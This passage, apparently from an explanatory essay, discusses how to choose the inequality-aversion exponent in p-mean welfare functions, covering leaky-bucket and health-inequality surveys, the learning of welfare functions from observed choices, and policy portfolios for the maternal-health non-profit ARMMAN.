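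Kim and colleagues also mention language models, which developers often train on people's ratings of their answers. Raters disagree, and an average can hide a group that the model serves badly, so some researchers combine the groups' rewards with Nash, egalitarian or alpha-fair welfare. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) build portfolios of language models for weighted sums of qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, rather than for p-means. They note that the earlier guarantees for p-means do not directly extend to this kind of training. Their bound on portfolio size grows exponentially with the number of qualities because each has its own weight, whereas a p-mean has a single exponent however many people it covers.

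### Asking people how much waste they accept

A planner who wants a single exponent can ask the public. In the classic "leaky bucket" question, people say how much of a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one may be lost, and their answer implies a value of p.

Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, put such questions to students in Australia and Israel. The students were much less averse to inequality than economists usually assume when they measure inequality or design taxes, which means exponents closer to 1. Gini welfare generally fitted their answers better than the alternatives, including Atkinson's formula. Seidl (2003), in *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*, objected that the design kept the students from perceiving inequality as either formula measures it, and even forced them to answer as if they liked inequality.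 Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2010), in *A 'Leaky Bucket' in the Real World*, used a representative survey and still found that the estimates depended "dramatically" on the method of measurement.

Surveys about health can give far lower exponents. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) questioned 244 members of the public online and found a median Atkinson parameter of 10.95, or p = −9.95. With this exponent, a health gain to the poorest fifth of the population counts only six to seven times as much as the same gain to the richest fifth, although the exponent sounds almost egalitarian. It has to be extreme to produce that weight because the health gap between the two groups is small. A weight of seven at this exponent corresponds to the richest fifth having only about 19 percent more healthy years of life than the poorest.

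Carrying this exponent over to ARMMAN would be a mistake. Under policy A, younger mothers have 9 engaged weeks and older mothers 4. At p = −9.95, a small gain to an older mother would count about 7,000 times as much as the same gain to a younger one. Nobody in the English survey agreed to that. Using a p-mean means assuming that the weight depends only on the ratio between two people's utilities, and that the same rule holds for small and large ratios. A survey that covers only small gaps cannot test this assumption.

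The estimates also vary a lot. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* reviews 15 studies, of which eight found aversion to health inequality, two found none and five gave mixed results. Where researchers calculated Atkinson's parameter, it ranged from about 6 to 29. For the gap between the richest and poorest fifths, these values correspond to weights from about 3 to 166.

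The lowest numbers in that range came from a study that described the groups neutrally, and the higher ones from studies that described them as rich and poor. Other differences between the studies may explain this. But if people care more about a health gap when the worse-off group is also poor, no exponent can account for that, because a p-mean depends only on the utilities. ARMMAN's health workers would face the same issue when they compare groups by income or education. Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, extended this type of survey to American adults, who chose between pairs of policies that differed in health benefits and levels of inequality.

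### Inferring the exponent from choices

Past decisions may also reveal an exponent. For example, someone who prefers the allocation (6, 6, 4) to both (10, 10, 1) and (5, 5, 5) acts as if p were between about −2.40 and 0.23. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) study how much data this approach needs when the data are numerical welfare scores for lists of utilities, and when they are choices between two lists.

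If each person's weight is known, the number of scores needed does not depend on the number of people, and the number of choices needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. If the weights are unknown too, both requirements grow slightly faster than linearly with the number of people. Wrong answers multiply the number of choices needed by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the chance that an answer is wrong. This factor is about 1.6 when one answer in ten is wrong and 25 when four in ten are.

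The guarantees are very loose. For 18 people with known weights and no wrong answers, the bound requires about four million comparisons to be 95 percent sure that the learned exponent predicts choices at most 10 percentage points worse than the best exponent would. It also limits the error in predictions, not the error in the exponent. A preference for (6, 6, 4) in the example above fits a wide range of exponents, so learning from such choices could leave p uncertain and still predict well, until there were new options that those exponents rank differently.

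Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method on data from an American non-profit that delivers donated food. Earlier research had estimated how 18 donors, volunteers, dispatchers and recipient organisations valued possible deliveries. The researchers simulated the judgements to learn from by fixing an exponent and a set of weights and generating noisy scores or choices. They then tried to recover the exponent and weights. The learned exponent came closer to the true one as the data improved when they used scores, but it varied more when they used choices, at least for a true exponent of −1.62. They suspect that changing a negative exponent alters the predictions less than changing a positive one.

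In the test with scores, the true exponent was 2.72, which violates the Pigou-Dalton principle. The method can therefore produce an exponent that implies a decision-maker favours inequality. Such a result is useful for learning what someone's priorities were, but it is a poor reason to copy them. When the weights are unknown, it is also unclear whether an official who neglects a group gives it a low weight or cares little about inequality. In later work on weekly visits, Pardeshi and Singh take the welfare function as given.

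The 2024 paper acknowledges that imitating a decision-maker is ethically risky if the model is wrong. Its claim that using only weighted power means reduces this risk is doubtful. If the students who took the leaky-bucket survey thought in terms of rank, as in Gini welfare, the method would still fit an exponent to their answers, and that exponent would misdescribe their views.

### Who makes the value judgement

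With a portfolio, a health worker can compare each policy's effects on each group and choose one without knowing what an exponent is. Someone who prefers B to both A and C in the example acts as if p were between about −4.9 and 0.45, and doesn't need to pick an exact value. Colleagues who favour p = 0 and p = −3 can agree on B. A portfolio can also show that a dispute about exponents matters little for overall welfare, as in the health data.

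The worker who picks the policy still makes a value judgement, but whoever built the portfolio has already made part of it. At α = 0.9, the portfolio in the example contains only C. Under C, no p-mean is more than 8 percent below its best value, yet younger mothers have a third fewer engaged weeks than under A. A utilitarian would want to see A before deciding, but it is missing even at α = 0.95 and is guaranteed to appear only when α is above 0.962. The choice of α is therefore partly a value judgement. Anyone who presents a portfolio should at least add the best policy for p = 1, since the method can stop without including it.

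Kim and colleagues treat the exponent as a choice for the organisation's staff. The staff also decide which groups have a reward function and how each function is scaled. As with the food bank, the scale matters at every exponent except 0, so a portfolio that covers every exponent does not cover every scale.

ARMMAN could ask the mothers to choose instead. It already interviews them by phone, and a question about two calling policies, described by how many weeks each group keeps listening, is easier to answer than one about leaky buckets. Three policies give only three comparisons, which are too few to estimate an exponent precisely but enough to choose a policy. Mothers might well prefer the policy that favours their own group, so ARMMAN would have to ask them to judge without knowing which group they were in, or decide how to weigh their answers.
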